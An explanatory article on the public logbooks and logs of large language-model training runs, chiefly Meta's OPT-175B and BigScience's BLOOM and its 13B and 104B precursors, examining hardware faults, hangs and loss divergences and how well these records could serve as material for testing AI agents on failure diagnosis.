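# Public logbooks of large AI training runs as material for testing failure diagnosis

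## What goes wrong in a large training run, and what does diagnosing it involve?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Training the biggest ones takes weeks or months on hundreds or thousands of graphics processors (GPUs). This process, called a training run, usually consists of many separate jobs, because hardware failures, software bugs and numerical errors keep stopping them. Each time, engineers have to find the cause and get the run going again. A few organisations have published records of this work. These records might also be useful for testing AI agents, models that act through software tools over many steps, on the same kind of diagnosis.

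### How a run is put together

The BigScience research project trained BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, in 2022. According to Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*, the run took about three and a half months on 384 GPUs across 48 servers, or nodes, with another 32 GPUs as spares. Each node had eight GPUs.

A model of this size does not fit on one GPU, so engineers split the work in several ways at once. In data parallelism, several copies of the model each process a different slice of the data and then pool their results. In tensor parallelism, several GPUs split the matrices inside a single layer and each computes a piece. In pipeline parallelism, each group of GPUs holds a few consecutive layers and passes its output to the next group. *SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) lists the layout of Meta's Llama 3 405B run as tensor groups of 8, 16 pipeline stages and 128 data-parallel copies,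 which multiply to give the run's 16,384 GPUs.

Because the work is split this way, GPUs must constantly exchange data. They do this through collective operations, in which all the participating GPUs must take part before any can continue. A common one, all-reduce, combines an array of numbers from every participant and returns the result to all of them. Data-parallel copies use it to pool their gradients, the numbers the optimizer uses to work out how to change each weight. Training of this kind is synchronous, meaning that the GPUs move from step to step together. If one fails, the others wait at the next collective operation for data that will never arrive. A slow GPU slows the rest to its pace.

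Engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model and optimizer state, so that training can resume after a failure. Each BLOOM checkpoint took up 2.3 terabytes. To resume, an engineer or a script starts a new job from the last checkpoint, and the run loses any progress made since that checkpoint.

How often failures interrupt a run depends mostly on its size. Foreman (2026), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, a set of lecture slides from Argonne National Laboratory, gives the rule of thumb that a job's average time between failures is that of one node divided by the number of nodes. If a node fails about once a year, a job on 16,000 nodes fails about 44 times a day. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, expect a failure every 18 minutes at that scale. Each restart takes up to 10 minutes, which can leave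 only 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44% of the time, for training. They estimate that the useful share rises to 80% under their design, in which only the data-parallel copy with the fault drops out while the others carry on. One bad GPU stops the whole run because of the standard synchronous design, not because large clusters have to work that way. The older public logbooks all come from runs that used the synchronous design.

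### Three families of failure

A crash stops the job and usually leaves an error message. The cause may be a whole node dropping out, or a memory fault that the GPU's error-correcting code (ECC) cannot repair. On NVIDIA hardware, the driver writes a numbered fault code, called an XID, to the system log. Lablup analyzed a 504-GPU cluster that its own software managed, and the resulting report, *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), sorts these codes by the response they require. Code 79 means that a GPU has lost its connection to the rest of the server, and the node needs a reboot. Code 94 means that the hardware has contained an ECC error, and restarting the process is enough. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that failures with a clear error took about a minute to detect and between 2 and 15 minutes to pin down.

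Hangs and slowdowns are harder to diagnose. A hang is a job that stops making progress without reporting an error. When one GPU never enters a collective operation, every GPU that did enter it waits, and, as Wang points out, a healthy one may be the first to report a timeout. The GPU named in the log may therefore not be the faulty one. The usual alarm in PyTorch, the software library used in most of these runs, goes off after 30 minutes of waiting. *CCL-D* (2026), a paper on a system for diagnosing such faults, says this alarm gives no insight into the root cause. In Wan and colleagues' three months of data, hangs made up about 10% of all incidents, and one of them took more than an hour and a half of manual work to diagnose.

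A slow node can leave even less evidence. Lablup's operators repeatedly took certain nodes out of use because training had slowed, but they had no instrument that recorded the speed of each step, so they could spot a slow node only by comparing sessions.

The last family of failures is numerical. The job may run at full speed without raising an error while its calculations go wrong. The main indicator is the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text and should gradually fall. A loss spike is a sudden rise, from which the run may or may not recover. In a divergence, the loss rises and stays high, or becomes NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation).

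In runs that use the 16-bit number format FP16, another warning sign is a loss scale that keeps falling. FP16 cannot hold numbers much above 65,000, and it rounds very small ones to zero. The training program therefore multiplies the loss by a factor, the loss scale, to keep small gradients representable, and lowers that factor whenever a number overflows. An occasional drop is normal, but a continuing fall means that the overflows are not going away. Hugging Face describes several months spent on a 104-billion-parameter FP16 model whose loss kept diverging. For BLOOM, the engineers switched to BF16, a 16-bit format with the range of 32-bit numbers but much less precision, and training went far more smoothly. BF16 has its own limits, though. At Argonne, an 80-billion-parameter model went to NaN within 14 steps under three different optimizers, and Foreman notes that the gradients blew up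 one step before the loss did, while the loss was still flat.

Hardware can also cause numerical faults by returning wrong results without reporting an error, which is called silent data corruption. In a run on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical faults to seven servers, and the investigations took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had suddenly jumped by more than ten million. The engineers used the position of those parameters in the model to identify the server that held them.

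These families group failures by symptom, which is a poor guide to cause. Wan and colleagues examined a month of incidents in jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs to determine whether the infrastructure or the users' own code was at fault. The infrastructure caused 21 of 26 hangs, while the users' code caused 41 of 62 illegal memory accesses (a program touching memory it has no right to).

### Five steps of diagnosis

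It helps to divide diagnosis into five steps: noticing that something is wrong, locating the faulty part, identifying the cause, acting, and confirming that the action dealt with the cause.

A crash is trivial to notice. People can spot a hang because the log stops getting new lines. Recognizing a loss spike takes judgement, because every loss curve is a little noisy and somebody has to decide which bumps matter.

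Locating a failure means finding the node, GPU or network link at fault or, if the problem is numerical, perhaps the layer of the model or batch of data. Automation has got furthest at this step. Salpekar and colleagues describe a tool that tracks which GPUs have joined each collective operation, builds a graph of which is waiting for which, and follows the graph to the end of the chain. They tested it by deliberately causing about 1,500 hangs, and it identified the right server in 97.8% of cases.

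Once engineers have identified the server, they still have to find the root cause, the fault that produced the symptoms. It might lie in the GPU, a cable, the driver, or code that was running there. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025), also from Meta, describes a case in which engineers traced a failure to a malfunctioning network card. Finding the root cause often still needs people. *ARGUS* (2026), a paper on a monitoring system for clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs, reports that confirming a root cause relies on engineers' expertise. Some causes appear only at full scale. Lablup reports a storage bottleneck that slowed a job on 60 nodes but had never appeared in tests on two to four. Five organisations had to share their monitoring data to find it.

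Acting on a failure can mean restarting the run, replacing a node, returning to an earlier checkpoint, or changing the code or training settings. This can happen before anyone knows the cause. When quick checks fail, ByteDance's system removes a whole group of suspect machines without working out which one is faulty, because thousands of GPUs would sit idle during the search.

Confirming the cause is the step that people skip most easily. In a case from Foreman, a job at Argonne logged step 37 at 21:06 on 23 May 2026 and then stopped logging. A watchdog program killed it thirty minutes later. There was no error message, so the recovery script replaced the node that hosted the first process, without evidence that it was faulty, and restarted the job. The job then ran to step 296, where its time allocation ran out. The recovery worked very well without human intervention, but it reveals almost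 nothing about the cause. The script may have removed a bad node, or the fault may have been a passing one that any restart would have cleared. Foreman distinguishes transient faults, where a retry works, from systemic ones, where a retry reproduces the failure, but that distinction isn't enough to tell which explanation is right here. Confirmation can take hours. When ByteDance's engineers suspected silent data corruption in one run, they needed more than eight hours of offline stress testing to find the faulty machines.

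### What the public records can show

Public records of training runs come in three kinds. A chronicle is a dated account, written by the engineers during the run, of problems and what they did about them. The best known are Meta's logbook for its OPT-175B model and the BigScience notes on BLOOM. A raw log is the output of the training program, with losses, timings and error messages. A table of failure counts, like the one in Meta's report on Llama 3, lists how many interruptions the engineers attributed to each cause but doesn't describe individual interruptions.

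| Step | Chronicle | Raw log | Failure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Usually, with the first symptom | Yes: an error, a silence or a jump in the loss | No |
| Locate | Often | Only if a message names the right node | No |
| Identify the cause | What the engineers believed at the time | Rarely | A category, with no reasoning |
| Act | Yes | Indirectly, as a restart or a changed setting | No |
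| Confirm | If somebody wrote a follow-up | In part: whether the failure came back | No |

Only the chronicle can follow an incident from start to finish, and even there the stated cause is the opinion of people who were trying to save the run. Failure counts are less reliable than they look. The table that Salpekar and colleagues give for their 32,000-GPU run lists 61 interruptions, or 9%, under "NCCL Watchdog Timeouts" (NCCL is NVIDIA's library for collective operations). A timeout signals a problem, but the table doesn't give the cause of these 61.

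Public logbooks are also scarce. The engineer Stas Bekman lists them in an online handbook, and in February 2024 that page, ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024), had six entries: BigScience's experiments before BLOOM (2021); BLOOM, OPT-175B and the Chinese model GLM-130B (2022); and IDEFICS-80B, an image-and-text model from Hugging Face, and BloombergGPT (2023). Half of them come from Hugging Face or from BigScience, the project it led. The list is this short even though the page asks readers to send in any logbook that is missing.

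Most newer records differ in form from the old logbooks. Lablup's analysis of the late-2025 training of Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model, consists largely of counts and statistics with a few worked cases, and it notes that public evidence of this sort remains limited. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* covers failures and debugging, including a run that was restarted after a trillion tokens (word fragments). But the team chose to tell an organised story instead of listing everything they did, so it is easier to read but a weaker record of what anyone knew at the time. Argonne's published notes on its AuroraGPT runs, which include a write-up of the silent hang in May, come closest to the old logbooks.

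### Why diagnosis at this scale is seldom tested

An agent evaluation has three main parts: a task, an environment and a grader. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with set inputs and criteria for success, and a grader as the logic that scores the agent's performance. The environment is the files and tools the agent works with. For diagnosis, the task might be to explain why a job died, the environment a folder of logs and code, and the grader a comparison with the known cause. Few such tests exist for large clusters, partly because most software benchmarks score repairs. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DistDebug-Bench*, object that a patch may suppress a symptom without fixing the root cause. Their own test does score diagnosis, but on systems such as distributed storage, not on GPU training. Another reason is cost. *ResearchGym* (2026),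 a test of agents on AI research, ran on a single GPU. Deng, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *InfraDev*, found that benchmarks for AI infrastructure mostly stop at one GPU or one small GPU program; their own goes further, but gives each attempt only one eight-GPU node. Failures with known causes are also scarce. Cui, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *When Log Parsing Removes What Matters*, say that no earlier framework produced controlled, labelled failures in distributed GPU work, and theirs covers two kinds of fault on two GPUs. Labelled logs are somewhat less rare, since *GPUAlert* (2026) had already come with 474 of them in 15 classes of failure. But a fault that appears only at 60 nodes will not show up on two GPUs, and hardly anyone can afford to break a large cluster on purpose, whereas using the record of a past failure requires no cluster.

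## What does the OPT-175B logbook record?

OPT-175B is a 175-billion-parameter language model that Meta trained to match GPT-3, OpenAI's model of the same size. While the model was training, from November 2021 to January 2022, the engineers on call kept a shared document of what broke and what they did about it. Meta released all 114 pages in 2022, along with its other notes on the project. Meta AI's announcement, *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, says the company was following publication guidelines from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and civil-society groups. Few developers have done the same, and the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) still cites Meta's logbook as a rare example of a complete one.

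The entries run from newest to oldest. In a Hacker News thread under a comment by nharada, another reader noted that the engineers used no special software and added each entry at the top of the file. Anyone who starts at page one therefore reads about the outcome of a problem before reading about the problem itself. Many entries are only a few words long. The paper on the model and an account of a talk by the paper's first author, Susan Zhang, help explain the reasoning behind them.

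### A month of false starts

Zhang gave the talk at a machine-learning workshop in December 2022, and Teague published unofficial notes on it in *Has It Trained Yet?* (2022). The notes contain at least one error: they give the training data as 300 million tokens, while the paper gives 300 billion. But they cover the early weeks of the project, which the paper mostly skips.

According to these notes, five engineers had about 1,000 GPUs for three months. (A post on the fast.ai forum, *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*, gives the number of people as nine, perhaps because the on-call rota was larger than the core team.) The engineers had calculated that uninterrupted training would take about 33 days, leaving roughly two months for design and tuning.

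The engineers spent the first month on about ten false starts. They reduced the weight decay, a setting that pulls the model's weights towards zero, moved other settings closer to those of GPT-3, and adjusted how they limited large gradients. They often reversed a change after trying it. They also found a bug in the code for tensor parallelism. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes that uses the logbook as its main example, adds that the bug had made some of the early tuning runs worthless.

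This bug is one of the clearest root causes in the logbook, and it casts doubt on the engineers' earlier conclusions. Someone who had blamed a bad run on the weight decay was judging that setting with broken code. A test writer who accepted the early conclusions without checking them would copy those mistakes.

Run 11 was the first attempt at full scale. The engineers kept changing it: they lowered the limit on gradients, tried a formula from the literature that they hoped would add stability, swapped the model's activation function from GeLU to ReLU, and changed how the model represents the position of each word. The loss scale sometimes dropped to zero, and the engineers learned to hold a few GPUs in reserve for hardware failures. Eventually the curves looked bad enough that they abandoned run 11 and started run 12, which produced the final model after many restarts.

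The team made so many changes in so little time that nobody could say afterwards which of them had helped. Zhang told the workshop that the team had no formal process for experiments and settled most questions by debate. In the abstract of a later talk, which Fu (2023) posted for a Stanford audience in *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77*, Zhang says the experimentation looked "rather haphazard" and gives limited computing time as the reason. The engineers wrote in the logbook that leaving the nodes idle cost $2,500 an hour and that they strongly discouraged it.

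### Swapping out nodes

The hardware failures were more routine. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that when the engineers had to restart the run by hand, they paused it and ran diagnostic tests to find the problem nodes. They cordoned off the flagged nodes so that no job could use them, then resumed from the last checkpoint.

The cluster used a scheduler called Slurm, which lists each node as allocated to a job, idle, or drained (out of service because someone suspects a fault). Spare nodes had to be ready. The team had 1,024 GPUs and trained on 992, leaving 32, or four nodes of eight GPUs each.

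One logbook entry quoted in the course notes reads "Node down - requeue for 12.52a". The engineer saw that a node had dropped out and put the job back in the queue under a new label in the run 12 series. The entry gives no suspected cause or lesson. Another reads, in full, "We need to swap out 68." It records a decision about node 68 but not the symptom that led to it. A third, "Replaced node-[1,39] in cloud UI", records that someone replaced nodes 1 and 39 through the cloud provider's control page. An engineer on the team could have filled in the rest from memory or from that day's chat. A stranger or an AI agent would need the system logs from those nodes to diagnose the failures.

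A very different entry came up in the Hacker News discussion. The cloud provider was topping up the team's reserve of spare nodes when someone there mistyped and deleted the entire cluster. Unusually, the cause is clear, presumably because the provider admitted the mistake. Meta could not have found it by analyzing its own logs, because from inside the training job a typing mistake looks much like a power cut, with all the nodes vanishing at once.

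The team rented its machines, which limited what it could find out. Teague's notes mention parts of the hardware and software stack that the engineers couldn't access. They could establish that a node failed its tests and get another one, but it was largely up to the provider to find out whether the fault lay in a memory chip, a cable or a driver.

In their paper, Zhang and colleagues report that hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and the replacement of over 100 hosts (nodes) in about two months. They also estimate that there were 70 or more automatic restarts, in which a script resumed the job, based on the difference between the number of hosts replaced and the number of manual restarts.

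That subtraction assumes that each restart removed exactly one host. The entry about nodes 1 and 39 suggests that engineers sometimes replaced two together. If the manual restarts removed two hosts on average, they would account for 70 of the hundred or so hosts, leaving only about 30 automatic restarts. The estimate could also be too low, because a restart that cleared a temporary fault and kept the same nodes would not appear in the host count.

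Later writers have tended to drop the caveat. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives more than 105 restarts, or one every 14 hours, as fact. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, cites a different figure from Meta's records of over 40 interruptions in two weeks, or about one every eight hours, from hardware, infrastructure and outside causes. This is more than the 35 manual restarts the OPT-175B paper reports for the whole run, so it must include automatic restarts, problems other than hardware, or both.

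Despite this uncertainty, the hardware was clearly unreliable. With 105 restarts in 60 days on 124 nodes, each node would have failed about once every 70 days, roughly five times the once-a-year rate in Foreman's example.

### When the loss diverged

The engineers' reasoning about the numerical failures is easier to follow. They stored the model's weights in FP16, the format that had also caused problems in BigScience's 104-billion-parameter run, and kept the optimizer's state in 32-bit numbers. Zhang said at the workshop that not using BF16 was an oversight.

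The engineers noticed that around the time the loss diverged, the loss scale crashed to 0 and the norm of the final layer's activations rose sharply. Activations are the numbers a layer outputs, and their norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) measures their overall size.

The three could plausibly be connected. Very large activations can lead to gradients too big for FP16. Each overflow makes the training program skip an update and lower the loss scale, and if this continues long enough, the model stops getting useful updates. But Zhang and colleagues claim only a correlation. According to Teague, trouble with the loss scale often came before the instability, which made it a useful warning whether or not it was the cause.

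The engineers then had to choose which checkpoint to restart from. The latest was not always safe, because the trouble might have begun before it was saved. They looked for a checkpoint where the loss scale was still at least 1.0 and after which the activation norm would fall instead of growing without limit. The loss scale can be read directly from a log, but checking the norm requires looking at the later curve or trying a restart.

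They resumed from that checkpoint with a lower learning rate, which makes the optimizer change the weights by less at each step. They had originally planned for the rate to rise to 0.00012 over the first 2,000 steps and then fall linearly to a tenth of that. They also cut the rate by hand during the run, which visibly affected how well the model predicted text it had not trained on.

Early in training they also tightened gradient clipping. Clipping sets a maximum, *c*, for the norm of the gradient *g*, and shrinks any gradient that exceeds it:

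$$g \leftarrow g \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{c}{\lVert g \rVert}\right)$$

The team lowered *c* from 1.0 to 0.3, so a gradient with a norm of 2 would shrink to 0.3 instead of 1. This limits how far one bad batch of data can push the model.

The paper reports several other attempts, and not all of them worked.

| Change | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Restart from an earlier checkpoint with a lower learning rate | The job recovered and continued |
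| Lower the clipping limit from 1.0 to 0.3 | Helped with stability early in training |
| Reset the loss scale | Rescued some diverging jobs but not all |
| Install a newer version of Megatron, NVIDIA's library for training large models | Less pressure on activation norms, and faster training |
| Switch from the AdamW optimizer to plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) | Progress soon stalled, and the team switched back |

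Resetting the loss scale did not always work. If a loss scale stuck too low had been the only fault, the reset should have worked every time, so something else must have caused at least some of the divergences.

The switch from AdamW to SGD could have been even more informative. AdamW adjusts the step size separately for each weight, based on that weight's recent gradients, while SGD uses one learning rate for all of them. If AdamW was causing the divergences, they should have stopped under SGD. But the model barely learned under SGD, so the attempt didn't show whether AdamW was the cause. Teague's notes also describe an approximation of SGD, while the paper describes plain SGD, so it is unclear which one the engineers ran.

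The successful remedy is hard to interpret too. Each time, the team both went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate, so the recovery doesn't show which of the two was necessary. Some of the spikes might have passed without intervention. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog, Albert and colleagues, 2023) reports that a 546-billion-parameter model at Meta recovered from most of its loss spikes on its own within about a dozen steps.

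Five of the people who wrote that paper had also worked on OPT, Zhang among them. It came out fifteen months after the OPT run ended, and it still calls this kind of divergence "previously unexplained". The theory it proposes blames Adam, the optimizer of which AdamW is a variant. Leaving out some details, Adam computes its update *u* for each weight as

$$u = \frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \varepsilon}$$

where *m* is a running average of the weight's gradients, *v* is a running average of their squares, and *ε* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. While training is healthy, the gradients from one step to the next are close to independent, and the updates across a layer form a bell curve. Molybog and colleagues argue that when the gradients become correlated over time, Adam can enter a state in which its updates are large but have almost nothing to do with the direction that would reduce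 the loss. Deep models and large batches make this more likely.

They tested the idea on models with 7, 30, 65 and 546 billion parameters. The two smallest did not diverge explosively, the 65-billion model had moderate trouble, and the largest had pronounced spikes. (Size may not be the only factor, since Teague's notes record that a 66-billion-parameter OPT model was even less stable than the 175-billion one.) They also say that confirming Adam's role would require a comparison with another optimizer, such as SGD, in a similar setup. The OPT team's experiment with SGD had stalled too early to provide one.

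So the logbook is a good source for what the engineers did about a divergence but a poor one for why it happened, since they did not know the root cause themselves. Test writers could fairly ask an agent which checkpoint to restart from, but not what caused the divergence.

### How much time the failures cost

Estimates of how much of the run's time was wasted range from a third to more than half, and the 114-page logbook does not settle the question.

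A simple way to estimate uptime is to divide the 33 days of uninterrupted training that the team had expected to need by the number of days the run took. The calendar dates, 5 November to 6 January, span 63 days, which gives an uptime of about 52%. Zhang has given the length as 56 days, which gives about 59%. The missing week may be the abandoned run 11, though that is a guess.

*Characterizing GPU Memory Errors*, a set of workshop slides by Zhu, Sun and colleagues, cites the logbook for a total of 54 days, 18 of which (33%) were lost to errors. At $2,500 an hour, those 18 days would have cost about $1.1 million. The slides don't show the calculation behind the number, and they give the cluster about 922 GPUs instead of 992. The 2024 survey has the highest estimate of lost time. It compares an ideal time of about 25 days with an actual 57 and concludes that 56% of the run was "wasted handling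 various failures".

| Estimate | Length of run | Productive time | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected 33 days, against calendar dates | 63 days | 33 days | 48% |
| Expected 33 days, against Zhang's figure | 56 days | 33 days | 41% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 54 days | 36 days | 33% |
| *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* | 57 days | 25 days | 56% |

The gap between 25 and 33 productive days probably comes from different counts of the calculations needed, not from failures. Training is usually estimated to take six calculations per parameter per token, which makes 3.15 × 10²³ calculations for 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. At the paper's rate of 147 trillion calculations per second on each of 992 GPUs, the job takes 25.0 days, which matches the survey. But developers of large models often save memory by discarding intermediate results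 and recomputing them when needed. This raises the count to about eight calculations per parameter per token and the time to 33.3 days, which matches the team's plan. If this explains the two figures, the survey counted about eight days of ordinary computing as waste.

Both methods also assume that each GPU always ran at 147 trillion calculations per second, but the paper gives that speed as a maximum. At a lower average speed, the same work would have taken longer, leaving less time to count as downtime. Both methods also count all the remaining time as lost to failures, including any time when healthy nodes sat idle while the team made a decision.

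The 33% figure may count only outages. When the loss diverges and engineers return to an earlier checkpoint, they discard hours of training, but the GPUs were running during those hours, so a tally of outages from the logbook would omit them. Subtracting 18 days from 54 leaves 36 days of running, three more than the plan required, and repeated work could easily fill three days. On that reading the slides are compatible with the 33-day plan, but nobody can check this without knowing how the figure in the slides was calculated.

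### What the record preserves of each step

Acting is the best recorded of the five steps of diagnosis. The engineers noted node swaps, restarts and changed settings, often with the node or job number. They also wrote down what they meant to achieve by a change, which, according to the course notes, a loss curve can't show.

The logbook is less consistent in recording how the engineers noticed problems. They spent large parts of the day watching training metrics plotted in a program called TensorBoard, and someone had to decide that a particular bump in a curve was worth stopping for. An entry that starts with the decision leaves out that judgement and the bumps that people looked at and rightly ignored. The ignored bumps would be valuable in a test, because an agent that raises an alarm at every bump is no use on a real run.

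Locating a hardware fault usually means identifying a node number. The engineers traced divergences only as far as the activations of the final layer, where they saw the symptom, though the problem may have begun elsewhere. They had earlier left parts of the Pile, a large text collection, out of the training data, in some cases because those parts tended to cause gradient spikes in a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

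The largest gap is the lack of tests to confirm what caused a failure. Molybog and colleagues describe how Google's engineers handled loss spikes while training PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model. The engineers went back about 100 steps and skipped the batches of data around the spike, and it did not return. They then fed the skipped batches to the model later and still saw no spike, so the data alone could not have been the cause. Zhang and colleagues report no comparable test for OPT-175B. They could have designed a simple one by restarting from the same checkpoint at the old learning rate to see whether the loss diverged again, but running it would have tied up the whole cluster to answer a question about a run that was already working again.

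## What do the BigScience notes on BLOOM and its forerunners record?

BigScience trained BLOOM on Jean Zay, a French government supercomputer. In 2021, before starting on BLOOM, BigScience engineers used the same machine to train a 13-billion-parameter model and attempt a 104-billion-parameter one. They kept notes on all three runs. ML Engineering lists separate chronicles for the 104-billion-parameter experiments, the preparations for BLOOM and BLOOM itself.

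Meta's engineers mostly noted decisions, but BigScience's often pasted in the evidence as well, such as the error message from a crash or the log lines from before and after a loss spike. A reader can therefore check their reasoning and sometimes add to it.

BigScience also published the full logs and metrics. While BLOOM was training, a script uploaded the log every hour, and BigScience posted a command that let anyone follow it. The metrics are in BigScience's *tr11-176B-logs* (2022), where automatic uploads ran from 11 March 2022, the day training started, until 6 July. An outsider can therefore examine the hours before a failure without relying on the excerpts an engineer chose.

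### The 13-billion-parameter run

The engineers finished this run on 7 September 2021, after about five weeks and 300 billion tokens. They started on 16 nodes of four GPUs each and later used 64, and for a while 128. Three problems recorded in the chronicle had very different outcomes.

In the first, a job crashed after more than ten hours with a bus error, which means that a process tried to use memory the system couldn't supply. The process belonged to the data loader, which fetches training text and passes it on through shared memory, an area that several processes can use. According to the error message, shared memory might have run out, and raising the limit might help.

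The engineers had good reason to doubt this, because each node had 94 GB of shared memory and a node that had been training for two hours was using only 336 KB of it. A colleague checked every node from the crashed job and found the same setup and the same negligible use. The data loader also needed very little shared memory, since each copy of the model was spread over two nodes that loaded data only once between them.

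But these checks came after the crash, so they would have missed anything that had only briefly filled the memory on one node. The engineers wrote a command that checked all the nodes every ten seconds and printed any whose use was not at 1%, which could have caught a second occurrence. They also wondered whether one particular node was at fault, but they couldn't tell because the error lines did not show which node they came from. The same gap caused trouble later, when the scheduler put a new job back on a node with a faulty GPU. Two more 20-hour jobs then ran without trouble, and the engineers wrote that they didn't know what had happened.

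An agent that only repeated the error message would blame a shortage of shared memory, the one explanation the engineers had evidence against.

The second problem was a sudden jump in the loss at iteration 29,050. The program printed a line every ten iterations, and the engineers copied these into the chronicle:

| Iteration | Loss | Loss scale |
|---|---|---|
| 29,030 | 2.77 | 32,768 |
| 29,040 | 2.77 | 65,536 |
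| 29,050 | 7.34 | 8,192 |
| 29,060 | 8.72 | 4,096 |
| 29,070 | 7.65 | 4,096 |
| 29,080 | 7.19 | 4,096 |
| 29,090 | 6.85 | 4,096 |

A loss of 2.77 means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 16. At 8.72, the probability is about 1 in 6,000, so the model had lost most of its ability to predict text within twenty steps. It took about 500 iterations of 22 seconds each, or roughly three hours, to recover. A second spike, half as high, followed a little later and passed quickly. The engineers discussed possible causes but reached no definite answer.

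The table shows that the loss scale doubled just before the jump. This may have contributed, since a larger multiplier makes overflow more likely, but a high loss scale can't have been enough on its own. The program routinely raises the loss scale after a stretch without overflows, and by iteration 43,680 the scale was 131,072 while the loss was a healthy 2.64.

The gradients might have given a better clue, but these log lines don't help. All of them give the gradient norm as exactly 0.000, which cannot be right for a model that is learning. They also list no skipped iterations, although the loss scale fell by a factor of 16 and the program normally skips an update each time it lowers the scale. Both readings were probably faulty. The line for iteration 43,680 gives a gradient norm of 17,224.723, but the 13B program had apparently printed the norm without removing the loss scale. Dividing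 by the scale gives 0.13, almost the same as the 0.132 in BLOOM's log at the end of its first pass through the data. An agent that took these numbers at face value could wrongly diagnose vanished gradients at iteration 29,050 and exploding ones at 43,680.

Bad training text may also cause loss spikes. Bekman and Foreman (2024) say in *Understanding Training Loss Patterns* that a bad pocket of data is the usual cause, though they call many of their explanations educated guesses. They warn that the batch just before a spike often looks unremarkable, because the trouble may have begun many steps earlier. In the 13B run, even the ten-iteration interval in which the loss jumped contained 10,240 samples, or about 21 million tokens, which is far too much text to read. The engineers logged every iteration of the 104B run so that they could trace a spike to the text behind it, according to *tr8 104B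 wide*, BigScience's description of that experiment.

They did solve the third problem, which was that the files holding each layer's weights were about ten times larger than they should have been. In PyTorch, a tensor (an array of numbers) can be a view of part of a larger block of memory. DeepSpeed, one of the two libraries behind the training program, had allocated large blocks in advance to save time, and the layer weights were views into them. PyTorch's `torch.save` wrote the entire block to disk each time instead of only the part in the view.

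Given this explanation, the fix was to copy each tensor into its own memory before saving it. If the explanation was right, this would reduce the files to two bytes per parameter. The DeepSpeed team made the change, and the new files were ten times smaller. A script then shrank the old files in the same way.

The early entries also support the diagnosis. At the start of the chronicle, well before anyone remarked on the excess size, the engineers noted that ten checkpoints took up 4 terabytes, or 400 GB each. A 13-billion-parameter model needs about 182 GB: 26 GB for its 16-bit weights and 156 GB for the 32-bit weights and optimizer state. If the 16-bit weights take up ten times their proper space, the total rises to 416 GB, close to the recorded 400 GB.

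The engineers could also test a hypothesis properly when the test was quick. Their copy of PyTorch came with an old version of NCCL, and someone suggested that a newer one would speed up communication between nodes. They ran the training script on the same four nodes with three versions of PyTorch, one of which had the newer NCCL. Each took between 17 and 17.5 seconds per iteration, so they kept the old version. The test lasted about a hundred iterations, which was enough for that decision but couldn't rule out a difference at 64 nodes.

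### The 104-billion-parameter run

The engineers started this run to see what would go wrong. They expected instability in models above 100 billion parameters and tried to provoke it while they waited for other features to be ready. They never planned to finish the run. They made the model unusually wide, with only 32 layers and a hidden size (the number of values that represent each token inside the model) of 16,384. The ratio of hidden size to layers was 512, when 150 to 200 was normal.

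They got the instability they wanted and then couldn't get rid of it. Some attempts spiked and never recovered. Others diverged slowly without any spike. BigScience's summary of what the engineers tried, *Lessons learned*, is under a hundred lines long:

| Change | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Smaller random starting weights | A huge difference to stability |
| A layer norm after the word embedding | Helped a lot with spikes that the model could not recover from |
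| Halving the learning rate | Fruitful, but with a huge spike at iteration 11,500 |
| Going back to a checkpoint and skipping the data around the instability | Listed as a way to recover without a full restart |
| A different random seed | The problem usually moved elsewhere |
| A version of self-attention less prone to overflow | Did not work |
| Lowering Adam's beta2 setting from 0.999 to 0.95 | Did not work |
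| A different ratio of width to depth | Did not work |
| A longer warm-up of the learning rate | Did not work |
| Curriculum learning (here, starting with shorter sequences) | Did not work |

The smaller starting weights have the clearest explanation. Before training, the program fills the model with random numbers whose spread is set by a standard deviation, σ. Each output of a layer adds up about *h* products, where *h* is the hidden size, so the spread of the outputs grows with σ√*h*. A fixed σ that suits a narrow model will be too large for a wide one. The engineers switched to a formula from the literature:

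$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{2}{5h}}$$

For a later version of the model with a hidden size of 11,600, this gives 0.0059, and the team used 0.006. The default had been 0.02, more than three times as large. Bekman and Foreman (2024), in *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities*, recall that no attempt got past the first few thousand iterations until the team found this.

The extra layer norm came from an experiment with another library's "stable embedding", which combined a layer norm with a different way of choosing the starting weights. The engineers kept the layer norm, which rescales the numbers passing through it to a standard size, then multiplies them by learned weights and adds learned biases. Since the starting weights mattered so much in this run, it would be useful to know how much each half contributed, but the summary doesn't separate them.

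The evidence for the lower learning rate is weaker than the word "fruitful" suggests. After the spike at iteration 11,500, the model needed about 2,000 iterations to recover, and the engineers then put that attempt, experiment 11, on hold to try other approaches. The metrics files contain details that the summary omits. BigScience's *tr8-104B-logs* has a folder for experiment 11, and each file name in it includes the time the program opened the file. These times show that the program started at least six times between 18 and 22 October 2021. One file is only 4 kilobytes, and the next begins 39 minutes later, so the job that wrote it probably died almost at once.

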